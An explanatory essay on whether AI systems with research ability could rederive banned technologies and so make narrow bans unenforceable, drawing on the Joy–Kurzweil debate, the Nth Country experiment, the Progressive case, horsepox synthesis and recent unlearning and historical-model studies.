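# Whether AI systems with superhuman research ability make narrow technology bans unenforceable

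## What a narrow ban is, and the argument that AI makes it unenforceable

A narrow ban prohibits one specified technology or activity and leaves the surrounding field of science free. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons are narrow bans because they outlaw certain weapons but let other work in microbiology and chemistry continue. A broad limit restricts a whole field or general capability. A cap on how capable AI systems may become would be one example. Narrow bans are attractive because they hold back very little science.

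Some writers on AI safety doubt that narrow bans can be enforced once AI systems have general research ability. Such systems could form hypotheses, plan and interpret experiments, and solve problems across the sciences, including in fields they weren't specially trained in. They might therefore work out a banned technology from information the ban doesn't cover. If so, preventing the danger would require withholding the research ability itself, and societies would have to choose between broad limits on AI and no restraint.

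American export law is one example. The Export Administration Regulations and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information abroad, including some biological information. Both exempt what is already public, such as published findings or general scientific principles, but a company's confidential test results generally remain controlled. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a model that has learned only from public data can combine it into something no single source contained, and the result may count as new controlled information. If a secret came from a company's files, an official could ask who sent it to whom, but when a model works it out, nobody has sent it. Rederivation here means working out a withheld result from permitted knowledge, without anyone supplying it.

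### What a ban can forbid

A law or treaty can restrict what people know, what they can do, what they possess or what they actually do. Most bans combine these restrictions, but the four types fail in different ways.

A ban on knowing tries to keep information from people who lack it. Secrecy laws do this, as do export controls on technical data, which forbid the act of sending the data in order to keep others from learning it. The equivalent for an AI model is data filtering, in which a developer removes text on a topic before training so that the model never learns it. Governments have long tried to restrict research itself, and *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviews cases from cryptography and from nuclear, chemical and biological work.

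A ban on capability covers the means of making something, such as trained staff, equipment or a process that someone could start up at short notice. An agreement to limit a country's uranium enrichment is an example, because it restricts enrichment even if the country fully understands centrifuges. A ban on possession covers the finished product, such as a stockpile. A ban on conduct covers testing the product, selling it or using it in war. The chemical weapons ban works mostly by prohibiting possession and conduct, and much of the chemistry is in public textbooks.

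Rederivation directly undermines bans on knowing. These bans work by guarding the places where information is kept and by punishing leaks, and rederivation requires neither access to those places nor a leak. It has less effect on bans on being able, because it can replace the know-how but not the centrifuges. It affects bans on possession and conduct only indirectly. Once an inspector finds a stockpile, it doesn't matter how the owner learned to make it, so AI matters there only if it increases the number of people who could build one. Software is an exception because anyone who can write out a working program already has it, which leaves almost no difference between knowing, being able and possessing.

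So rederivation alone does not make narrow bans unenforceable in general. Anyone who argues otherwise must show that the loss of secrecy also makes the other kinds of prohibition unenforceable.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

The dispute is older than language models. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, opened it with a Wired magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he expected to shape the twenty-first: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials,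 so individuals and small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and feared it more because the products could copy themselves.

Joy rejected defensive shields because he thought they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left relinquishment, his term for holding back from the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the American decision to give up biological weapons and the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). These fit his proposal less well than he supposed, because he wanted to restrict the science and both conventions forbid only weapons.

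Joy wrote that a ban gets harder to verify in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. Nuclear work had been fairly easy to verify, because its civilian and military uses were reasonably distinct and a test explosion left radioactivity that others could measure. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide that way, and businesses everywhere were pursuing them. He therefore expected verification to require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He also expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

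Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the technologies were dangerous but opposed giving them up. In *Promise and Peril* (2000) he argued that nobody can stop a field like nanotechnology, because miniaturisation is leading to it in a great many unconnected projects. Giving it up would also deprive patients of future treatments. Worst of all, it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would hold all the expertise. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he wrote that stopping these technologies is not feasible "without adopting a totalitarian system".

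Kurzweil did support some limits. He described his disagreement with Joy as one about the "granularity of relinquishment", and he favoured the fine-grained kind. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under the "broadcast architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. The ban would be built into the hardware, because a machine could not replicate if the server withheld the instructions. Kurzweil conceded that this is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own code. He also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police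 surveillance.

Kurzweil's evidence that this mixture could work was the computer virus, which replicates itself but which defenders had kept to tolerable levels. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, without showing a calculation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a society that can tolerate a steady number of infected computers may not be able to tolerate even occasional engineered epidemics. His answer was that people respond far more vigorously to lethal threats. That may be true, but a vigorous response after the first release of a pathogen is a poor substitute for preventing that release.

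The philosopher Max More, who was on Kurzweil's side, raised a different objection in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He thought Joy's plan was hopeless and that fine-grained restraint would be useful only among people willing to take part, since less cautious developers would refuse that too. He concluded that open societies should move ahead quickly and build defences. His objection is hard to answer for a voluntary guideline, but a fine-grained ban backed by inspectors and penalties can do better, provided that few people are able to break it.

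### Language models as researchers

Large language models now put that proviso in doubt. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a passage of text. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody chooses the model's skills one by one, but a model that learns to predict chemistry papers well also learns some chemistry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the resulting design problem of reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones.

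Further training, on graded answers and on tasks with checkable results, teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length before it answers and decline certain requests. Users can then ask it questions directly or run it as an agent, with software that lets it search the web, run programs, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. Many leading models run on their developers' own servers, where the developer can monitor use and block requests. Others are open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone can run or alter them without the developer seeing how they use it.

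A model can produce a dangerous fact because it learned it in training, looked it up during the task, or worked it out. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours leaving such material out of the training data, and says a model without it would have to be capable enough to acquire or invent it. Developers can filter the training data and cut off web access, but people who doubt narrow bans worry that a model could still work out the information itself.

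By late 2026 the strongest models write professional software, solve some open problems in mathematics and carry out well-specified research tasks under human direction. They are less reliable at choosing worthwhile questions or judging their own answers, and people still do most laboratory work. The doubts about narrow bans are therefore partly a forecast, since they concern somewhat better systems that many people can use.

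Such a system would be a particular problem for Kurzweil's middle position. Getting from the science that a fine-grained ban permits to the device it forbids takes expert work, and the ban holds as long as few people are both willing and able to do that work. An AI researcher for hire would reduce the work for everyone at once, including people whom professional guidelines never reached. Kurzweil had already conceded much of this argument. He agreed that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, which means that permitted knowledge is closely related to the forbidden result. He also said in his 2004 statement that each level of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication. If fine-grained restraint fails, the remaining options are Joy's remedy or none, and Joy's remedy would now have to limit how competent machines become more than what people may study.

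### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The rederivation premise.** An AI system with general research ability can work out what a narrow ban forbids from permitted knowledge, that is, from everything the ban leaves people and AI systems free to learn and use.
2. **The inseparability premise.** Nobody can make the system unable to do this without removing much of its general competence.
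3. **The sufficiency premise.** Having the knowledge is close to having the working technology.
4. **The no-other-restraint premise.** Nothing else, such as refusal by the AI system, monitoring or control of materials, can stop the use of the knowledge at a tolerable cost.

*Conclusion:* once such systems are widely available, narrow bans are unenforceable, and the choice lies between broad limits on AI and no restraint.

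The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. Whether the premises are true may depend on the technology, so the argument could be right about only some bans.

The rederivation premise would fail if strong AI systems, given the surrounding science but no material on the topic itself, kept failing to recover the missing result however long they worked. It would also fail for any technology whose crucial step is a measurement that reasoning cannot replace. Humans discovered every existing dangerous technology without being told the answer, which supports the premise, but they had laboratories and often years to work.

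To refute the inseparability premise, someone would have to remove a model's capability in one dangerous domain, keep its other abilities intact, and show that the model could not regain the capability by reasoning. Deleting stored facts is not enough, because the model may still be able to work them out with the same reasoning skill that makes it useful to a chemist or an engineer.

It would be strong evidence against the sufficiency premise if people with complete and correct instructions still regularly failed. They might lack materials or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. An AI assistant complicates this test because, unlike a manual, it can answer questions during a procedure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has suggested that sufficiently advanced systems may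 supply some knowledge that was previously tacit. If so, past failures with good documents would be a less reliable guide to whether people would fail with a good assistant.

The no-other-restraint premise is the most vulnerable of the four. It covers every possible restraint, so a single one that works without an unacceptable sacrifice refutes it for the technology in question. Much depends on which sacrifices count as acceptable. Joy was willing to give up privacy for verification, and anyone who is not will find the premise easier to accept.

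His rule about verification also applies to AI models. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it acknowledged that the same queries can be beneficial from a biology researcher and dangerous from a malicious user. The company gave Mythos 5 to a selected group and released Fable 5 to the public with blocks on certain subjects. This is already a restraint of the kind the premise dismisses, and it tries to sort users because a query alone isn't enough to tell whether the person asking is dangerous.

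### Enforceability as a matter of degree

"Unenforceable" sounds like a yes-or-no property, but no ban stops every violation. Burglary is illegal and common, and few people conclude that the law against it is pointless. A more useful definition makes enforceability a matter of degree: a ban is enforceable to the extent that it keeps violations down to a number that society can bear, at a cost that society will pay. A simple relation shows what this number depends on:

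violations = willing actors × share able × (1 − share stopped)

Willing actors are the people or groups who would break the ban if they could. The "share able" is the fraction of them with the knowledge, skill and means to succeed if nobody intervenes. The "share stopped" is the fraction of willing and able actors whom someone catches, blocks or turns back before they succeed. The figures below are invented to illustrate the relation.

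| Situation | Willing actors | Share able | Share stopped | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI help | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| AI help, same enforcement | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 20 |
| AI help, stricter enforcement | 1,000 | 20% | 99.5% | 1 |

In the first row, ten actors are able to violate the ban and one succeeds. If AI makes 20% able, two hundred could succeed, and holding violations at one means stopping 199 of them. The share of able actors stopped must then rise from 90% to 99.5%, which reduces the allowable misses from one in ten to one in two hundred. Whether a society must go that far depends on the harm. Twenty violations of a ban on an illegal drug would pass unnoticed, whereas one violation of a ban on an engineered pandemic could be too many.

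If the rederivation, inseparability and sufficiency premises all hold, the share of actors able to do what the ban prohibits will rise greatly. Under the no-other-restraint premise, the share who are stopped from doing it cannot rise enough to compensate.

The relation also implies that violations could rise twentyfold even if the number of willing actors held steady, because most of them had been failing for lack of ability. A reassuring argument from the original debate doesn't account for this. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology equals the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant through the ages.

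The three terms affect one another. If a crime becomes easier, more people may be willing to attempt it. Newcomers who rely on AI may be clumsier than trained experts and easier to catch, and defenders can use the same systems, as Kurzweil's picture of a race between attack and defence would suggest. The relation can't predict anything without real numbers, and for most weapons those numbers are guesses.

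States need separate treatment. There are few of them, and the rich ones could already build many forbidden weapons, so AI can hardly raise the share able. What holds them back is largely a calculation. A state that weighs costs and benefits will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

For illustration, if the penalty is five times the gain, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter. AI could weaken this deterrence by making a secret programme smaller, with fewer scientists to recruit and fewer purchases for an intelligence service to notice, but it could also help the inspectors.

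Deterrence does little against the "extreme individuals" of Joy's essay, some of whom expect to die in the attempt and so fear no penalty. A society has to rely on their being unable to build the weapon, or on stopping them first. AI that can rederive the missing knowledge would therefore do the most damage to a ban that has worked against small groups mainly because they don't know how to build the weapon, and much less to a treaty among states that could all build it already.

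## How people have worked out secret weapons knowledge on their own

People were working out guarded weapons knowledge from open sources long before language models existed, so there is already some human evidence for the rederivation premise. After the Second World War, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania held seminars on the subject. They used prewar papers on nuclear fission and the Smyth report, a technical history of the American bomb project that the government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. None of them was an expert in the topics they presented, which was the point, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. A better-documented attempt began at a weapons laboratory in 1964.

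### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials in the early 1960s did not know how many countries would follow the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in building nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and analysts called the unknown next builder the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to see whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the declassified parts of the experiment's records.

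Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no background in weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that a weapons designer's raised eyebrows might give away an answer. All three held security clearances, since American law treated any bomb design they produced as secret from the start.

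The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took two and a half, most of it part-time. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total at three man-years. The designers said they had duplicated each other's work early on and had put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. They had also picked the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished the other much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. A team in a hurry would therefore probably have needed less than three man-years.

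James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, eventually told the team that their device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The State Department described the design as workable in a notice of a briefing. But according to the Nuclear Museum, Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's detailed calculations differed from the team's. The censors removed so much of their critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. Nobody built the device, so these are expert opinions rather than test results, though the experts had built real weapons.

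Two facts limit how far the result generalizes. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The committee also stood in for the support teams that would have run experiments in a real Nth country, and its members were senior Livermore staff. So the experiment tested whether good physicists could design a bomb from open literature with experimental help on request, which is easier than designing one by reading and reasoning alone.

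### A student's paper and a magazine article

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, tried something similar in 1976 with far less support. He wanted to show that the United States needed tighter control of plutonium, because even an ordinary student could design the rest of a bomb. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no classified information. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon* recounts that Phillips found almost everything he needed in public sources, guessed at the one important part he couldn't find, and received an A. According to Time, the government classified his paper even though all its sources were public. Neither account reports a technical test of the design, and Lange recalls months of argument over whether it would have worked. The case is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, though it does involve someone without a doctorate.

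In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said that all of it came from unclassified sources. The editors had sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department offered to help rewrite the secret portions, and sued after the magazine refused. Its lawyers argued that the government could censor even public information if someone combined it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The same question now arises under American export law about AI models that combine public data.

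Judge Warren had to decide whether the secret in Morland's article was already public. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime bomb project, swore that the article's main concepts were not in the open literature. Other experts, in a statement printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the same concepts from public documents and reasoning. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with Bethe and stopped publication. He accepted that some of the information was public, but wrote that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or guess well. On this view, whether information is secret depends on who is reading it, and Warren also cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power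 of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

The injunction did not last. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret, the department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. After a newspaper published that letter too, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Trying to suppress the secret had probably helped reveal it, because classifying the Argonne letter suggested that the physicists were right.

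How much Morland and Hansen rederived is less certain. Officials suspected that weapons scientists had leaked to them. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* quotes one reply, that any mistakes the two men shared could have come from the same public materials. Some of those materials should not have been public. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs openly available at Los Alamos during the case, and the government reclassified them and closed the library. The Livermore team had also recorded possible security leaks in the open literature. Anyone who claims that a person or a machine has worked out a secret from permitted knowledge has to rule out that the permitted material already contained it.

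### Horsepox and the two smallpox laboratories

The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, to keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Its inspectors visit both every two years. This arrangement works only if locking up the virus is enough to keep it out of other hands.

David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, weakened that assumption by making the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, out of DNA ordered from a company. They were looking for a safer smallpox vaccine. They reported the work to a WHO committee in 2016, and it became public the following year. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* pointed out that the virus is no threat to human health. The work cost about $100,000 plus labour and took about six months, most of which *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication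 Era* attributes to waiting for the supplier.

Evans and Noyce had no secret to deduce, because the virus's genetic sequence was already public. They recovered the virus itself, which showed that scientists could assemble a virus that large. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, people had considered this infeasible for the whole family of viruses. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) disagree in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, saying that the feasibility had not been in doubt since 2010, when scientists did the same for a much larger bacterium.

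Estimates of the skill required differ even more. Noyce and Evans (2018) replied to critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their view was similar to that of DiEuliis and Gronvall, who doubted that the published method would transfer directly to smallpox but thought an experienced virologist could probably succeed by trial and error. According to the history of screening policies, however, many molecular biologists could carry out the horsepox protocol. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes the creation of variola itself as possible with public information and common laboratory procedures. None of these judgements rests on a trial with people outside the field, so any estimate of how many people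 could do the work is a guess.

The two-laboratory policy survived the synthesis of horsepox. WHO's advisers had already concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had raised the risk of smallpox returning, and WHO revised its rules the next year. The revised rules forbid anyone to try to produce live variola from DNA and forbid any other laboratory to hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. The policy therefore covers synthesis as well as the existing stocks. Vaccine is the fallback, and stockpiles around the world held an estimated 600 to 700 million doses in 2019. After the horsepox paper, the American government and DNA suppliers also began to consider stricter checks on DNA orders. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the two stocks for research, and it plans a review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

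A broader limit on the science would have had a downside. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists in one country rebuilt the new coronavirus from its shared sequence before the country had reported a case, and WHO's committee credited such methods with speeding up the response. Noyce and Evans conclude that governments should regulate the products of the technology and intercept the materials. They think attempts to oppose technological advances have always failed.

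### Why repeating a discovery is easier than making it

The Livermore designers compared themselves with wartime Los Alamos, which had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world. The Livermore designers' advantages were that they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of literature published since 1945. Someone who knows that something works has reason to continue after a failure and to look for the mistake in their own work. Without that knowledge, even simple errors can go undetected. Warren described how French physicists in the late 1930s left an elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

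Knowing roughly how something works can save a researcher more time than knowing only that it works. Suppose ten approaches look plausible, each takes a year to try, and exactly one succeeds. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 years on average. A researcher who knows only that one of them works faces the same average, but has no reason to give up after the third failure. A hint that narrows the ten to two cuts the average to 1.5 years. Warren feared that Morland's article could give a medium-sized country this kind of hint and let it bypass "blind alleys".

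The real cases don't show how much of the saving came from each. The first synthetic poliovirus, which a New York team announced in 2002 after three years' work, encouraged Evans. Kushner reports in *A Pox on Us All* that it convinced him no virus was truly extinct. Horsepox then took six months, but the price of synthetic genes had also fallen about 250-fold in ten years. The Livermore team is a counterexample, because everyone knew by 1967 that hydrogen bombs worked, yet the designers saw no way to produce a credible design for one without testing. They allowed that further study might change their minds.

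When a weapon already exists, people know that it can be built, and no ban can undo that. A ban on something nobody has built yet has a better chance of working, because a would-be violator must still find out whether it is possible. The ban itself makes this slightly easier, since it shows that somebody thought the technology worth forbidding.

### What an AI researcher would add

None of these projects produced a weapon. Phillips lacked the plutonium, and Warren noted that a hydrogen bomb also requires large, sophisticated industry. The horsepox team made a harmless virus, and Noyce and Evans say that variola DNA is not available by mail order. But none of these people wanted a weapon or went looking for the materials, so their cases can't show how well controls on materials would stop someone who did. Successes are also overrepresented in the record, because people who try to work out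 a secret and fail rarely end up in court or in the newspapers.

An AI system as capable as the Livermore physicists would make their kind of thinking much easier to obtain. Many copies could search the literature at once, without part-time schedules or embarrassment about asking basic questions. They could also give one another the criticism that Frank thought the isolated team had badly missed. For people without Morland's or Phillips's patience, a system could pick out the relevant facts and make the educated guesses. People would still have to run the experiments that Livermore's committee stood in for, obtain the materials and do the skilled work by hand. The human cases also show only that a route exists, not that AI systems can follow it.

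AI research ability makes less difference when the people who can get the materials already have the expertise. For a plutonium bomb, they mostly do. Livermore estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, while the design took three man-years. A government that can pay for the plants can find three physicists, so an AI designer would add few new nuclear powers. Making horsepox cost $100,000, and far more people can raise that much than have the training Noyce and Evans describe. An AI system would have saved Evans little time, since his team was mostly waiting for its DNA. It would make the most difference to people who have the money but not his training, provided that its advice can replace that training.

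## Whether AI systems can rederive what they were never taught

A language model that explains how a banned technology works may not have rederived it. As with the Livermore bomb design, the answer, or hints that made it easy to guess, may have been in the reading material. A fair test of rederivation needs a result chosen in advance, good evidence that the model has never seen it, a list of the knowledge and tools the model may use, and an objective way to check the answer. The number of attempts also matters, because one success in a thousand helps only a user who can tell it from the 999 failures.

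### Removing a result and asking for it back

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed a test of this kind that uses unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses knowledge. Researchers had developed unlearning mainly to protect privacy and copyright and to remove hazardous knowledge. Yang's test would remove a harmless scientific result and check whether the model could work it out again.

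The experimenter first chooses a result, such as a theorem, and lists its *forget-closure*. This consists of the result and all the statements, lemmas (minor results that help to prove major ones) and chains of reasoning from which a model could readily recover it. Deleting only the result would prove little, because models can often rebuild a deleted fact from related ones. The experimenter therefore makes the model unlearn the whole closure, then checks that the knowledge is gone by asking reworded questions, looking for traces in the model's internal activity, and testing whether a little retraining brings it back.

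The experimenter then gives the model only axioms and tools from outside the closure and has it try to derive the result. If the result is a theorem, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of the proof, and if it is an algorithm, a program runs it on hidden tests. The experimenter also tests the model on unrelated subjects to check that the unlearning hasn't damaged its general abilities.

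Yang's paper is a proposal without results. He thought either outcome would be informative, since success would show that a model can construct knowledge and failure would mark a limit. That holds only if the unlearning is precise. Otherwise, the model may succeed by remembering what the unlearning missed, or fail because the unlearning removed too much and damaged it.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into an experiment, using 20 well-known algorithms and three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a copy of the model to stop revealing it. A second AI model graded the answers and rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. After training, 90% to 96% of answers to probing questions met the standard of revealing nothing about it.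 The researchers then set programming problems that required the algorithm, with time limits meant to rule out slower methods. The model could run its code, and when a submission failed, a copy of the same model suggested what had gone wrong.

Without hints, the three models together rederived 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once. They rederived 11 of the 12 that a programming site rates as easier and none of the six it rates as harder. These are some of the success rates for the largest model, Gemma-4-12B. The broad hint described the general approach, and the detailed hint explained the algorithm step by step in ordinary language.

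| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | Broad hint | Detailed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the run of numbers with the largest sum | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes through a network | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Euclid | Finds the greatest common divisor | 38% | 41% | 67% |
| Prim | Joins up a network at the lowest total cost | 3% | 0% | 94% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Searches for a word in a text | 0% | 3% | 86% |
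| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers with fewer steps | 0% | 0% | 88% |

A model trained to forget Prim's algorithm rederived it in only 3% of attempts. This is surprising because the model had not been trained to forget Dijkstra's algorithm, which also builds a network outward one point at a time but uses a different rule for choosing the next point. Much of what looks like reasoning in these models may be recall. Merely preventing unaltered models from writing an algorithm's name reduced their success rate by 23 percentage points on average.

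Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit, because unlearning leaves traces that could help a model. But unlearning also lowered Gemma's score on competition mathematics from 82% to 68% on average, and to 46% in the copy that had lost one of the nine unrecovered algorithms. The training may have taught the models to avoid a topic as well as forget it, although their success with detailed hints suggests that they could still write the code. The problems also stated how fast the solution had to be, so the model could infer that a method that fast existed.

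The size of the models is a bigger limitation. At 4 to 12 billion parameters, they are much weaker than the leading systems, so their failures are poor evidence about what a leading system could do. Their successes are better evidence, because a stronger model should manage at least as much.

### How a forget-closure can grow to cover a field

Zhao and colleagues removed each algorithm but left most of the knowledge around it. Yang's design requires removing more, and it is hard to say where to stop. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6.

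Suppose an experimenter removes Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor, along with its name and every program that uses it. A model can still rederive the algorithm from a single fact, that any number dividing both 48 and 18 also divides their difference. In symbols, if *a* = *dm* and *b* = *dn*, then *a* − *b* = *d*(*m* − *n*). Someone who sees this can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and division with a remainder is a quicker way to do that. The experimenter would therefore have to remove this fact too, but it is only the ordinary rule for taking out a common factor, and a model without that rule can't do school algebra.

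A model could also rederive Euclid's method from geometry. It could fill a 48 by 18 rectangle with the largest squares that fit, then do the same with each leftover strip until nothing remains. The last squares have sides of 6, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and the steps are the same as Euclid's. An experimenter who blocks every such route will also leave the model unable to do arithmetic.

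Taken literally, Yang's definition doesn't limit how far the closure extends. The closure includes the building blocks that entail a result, so it would include a subject's axioms, which entail all its theorems. Yet his test also requires giving the model axioms from outside the closure. The word "readily" therefore has to set the limit, for instance at a certain number of reasoning steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that each idea can be reached directly from five others. A closure two steps deep then contains 31 ideas, one four steps deep contains 781, and one six steps deep contains 19,531. Real ideas overlap, so the true numbers would be smaller, but a field contains only so many ideas, and a deep enough closure will include most of them.

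How much related knowledge must be removed depends on how many steps of reasoning a model can manage. Removing the nearest ideas is enough to stop a model that can manage two steps but useless against one that can manage six. A narrow ban on knowledge therefore has to cover more of the surrounding science as AI systems improve, and developers who filter data as a safeguard must draw the same boundary. The failure with Prim's algorithm shows that the boundary can still be quite narrow for a weak model.

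### Models trained only on old text

If a model trains only on text from before a discovery, the discovery and everything that grew out of it should be missing, while the knowledge that led up to it remains. Researchers then don't have to list everything that has to be removed. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

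Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has about 3.3 billion parameters, was trained only on text written before 1900. Talkie, which has 13 billion, was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, its makers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), suggest asking such models for inventions that came soon after their cut-off, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They report no results from that test. They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This was a real but very small inference about something absent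 from its training.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, on multiple-choice school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
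| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old models, since some school science is newer than their training text. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its failure to discover quantum theory would not show that a competent system would fail too.

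Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. A single footnote about a discovery could spoil a test of whether a model can make that discovery itself. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and according to Levine and colleagues it could also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train it in conversation, which could have introduced more later ideas.

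More data would help with the weakness, but the supply of old text is limited, and much of it is badly scanned. In one comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Researchers can therefore run their cleanest test of rederivation only on models far less capable than the ones people worry about.

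### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of this test. Developers would train a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915 (*El test de Einstein*, El País, 2026). Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade.

A full test would need a committee of experts as well as old books. The committee would choose a discovery without telling the developers which, and assemble what scientists knew beforehand. The experts would then act as the AI system's research assistants, supplying the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time. They would also have to explain the problem without pointing to the clue that turned out to matter. Livermore's experiment in the 1960s worked in much the same way, with young physicists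 in place of the AI system.

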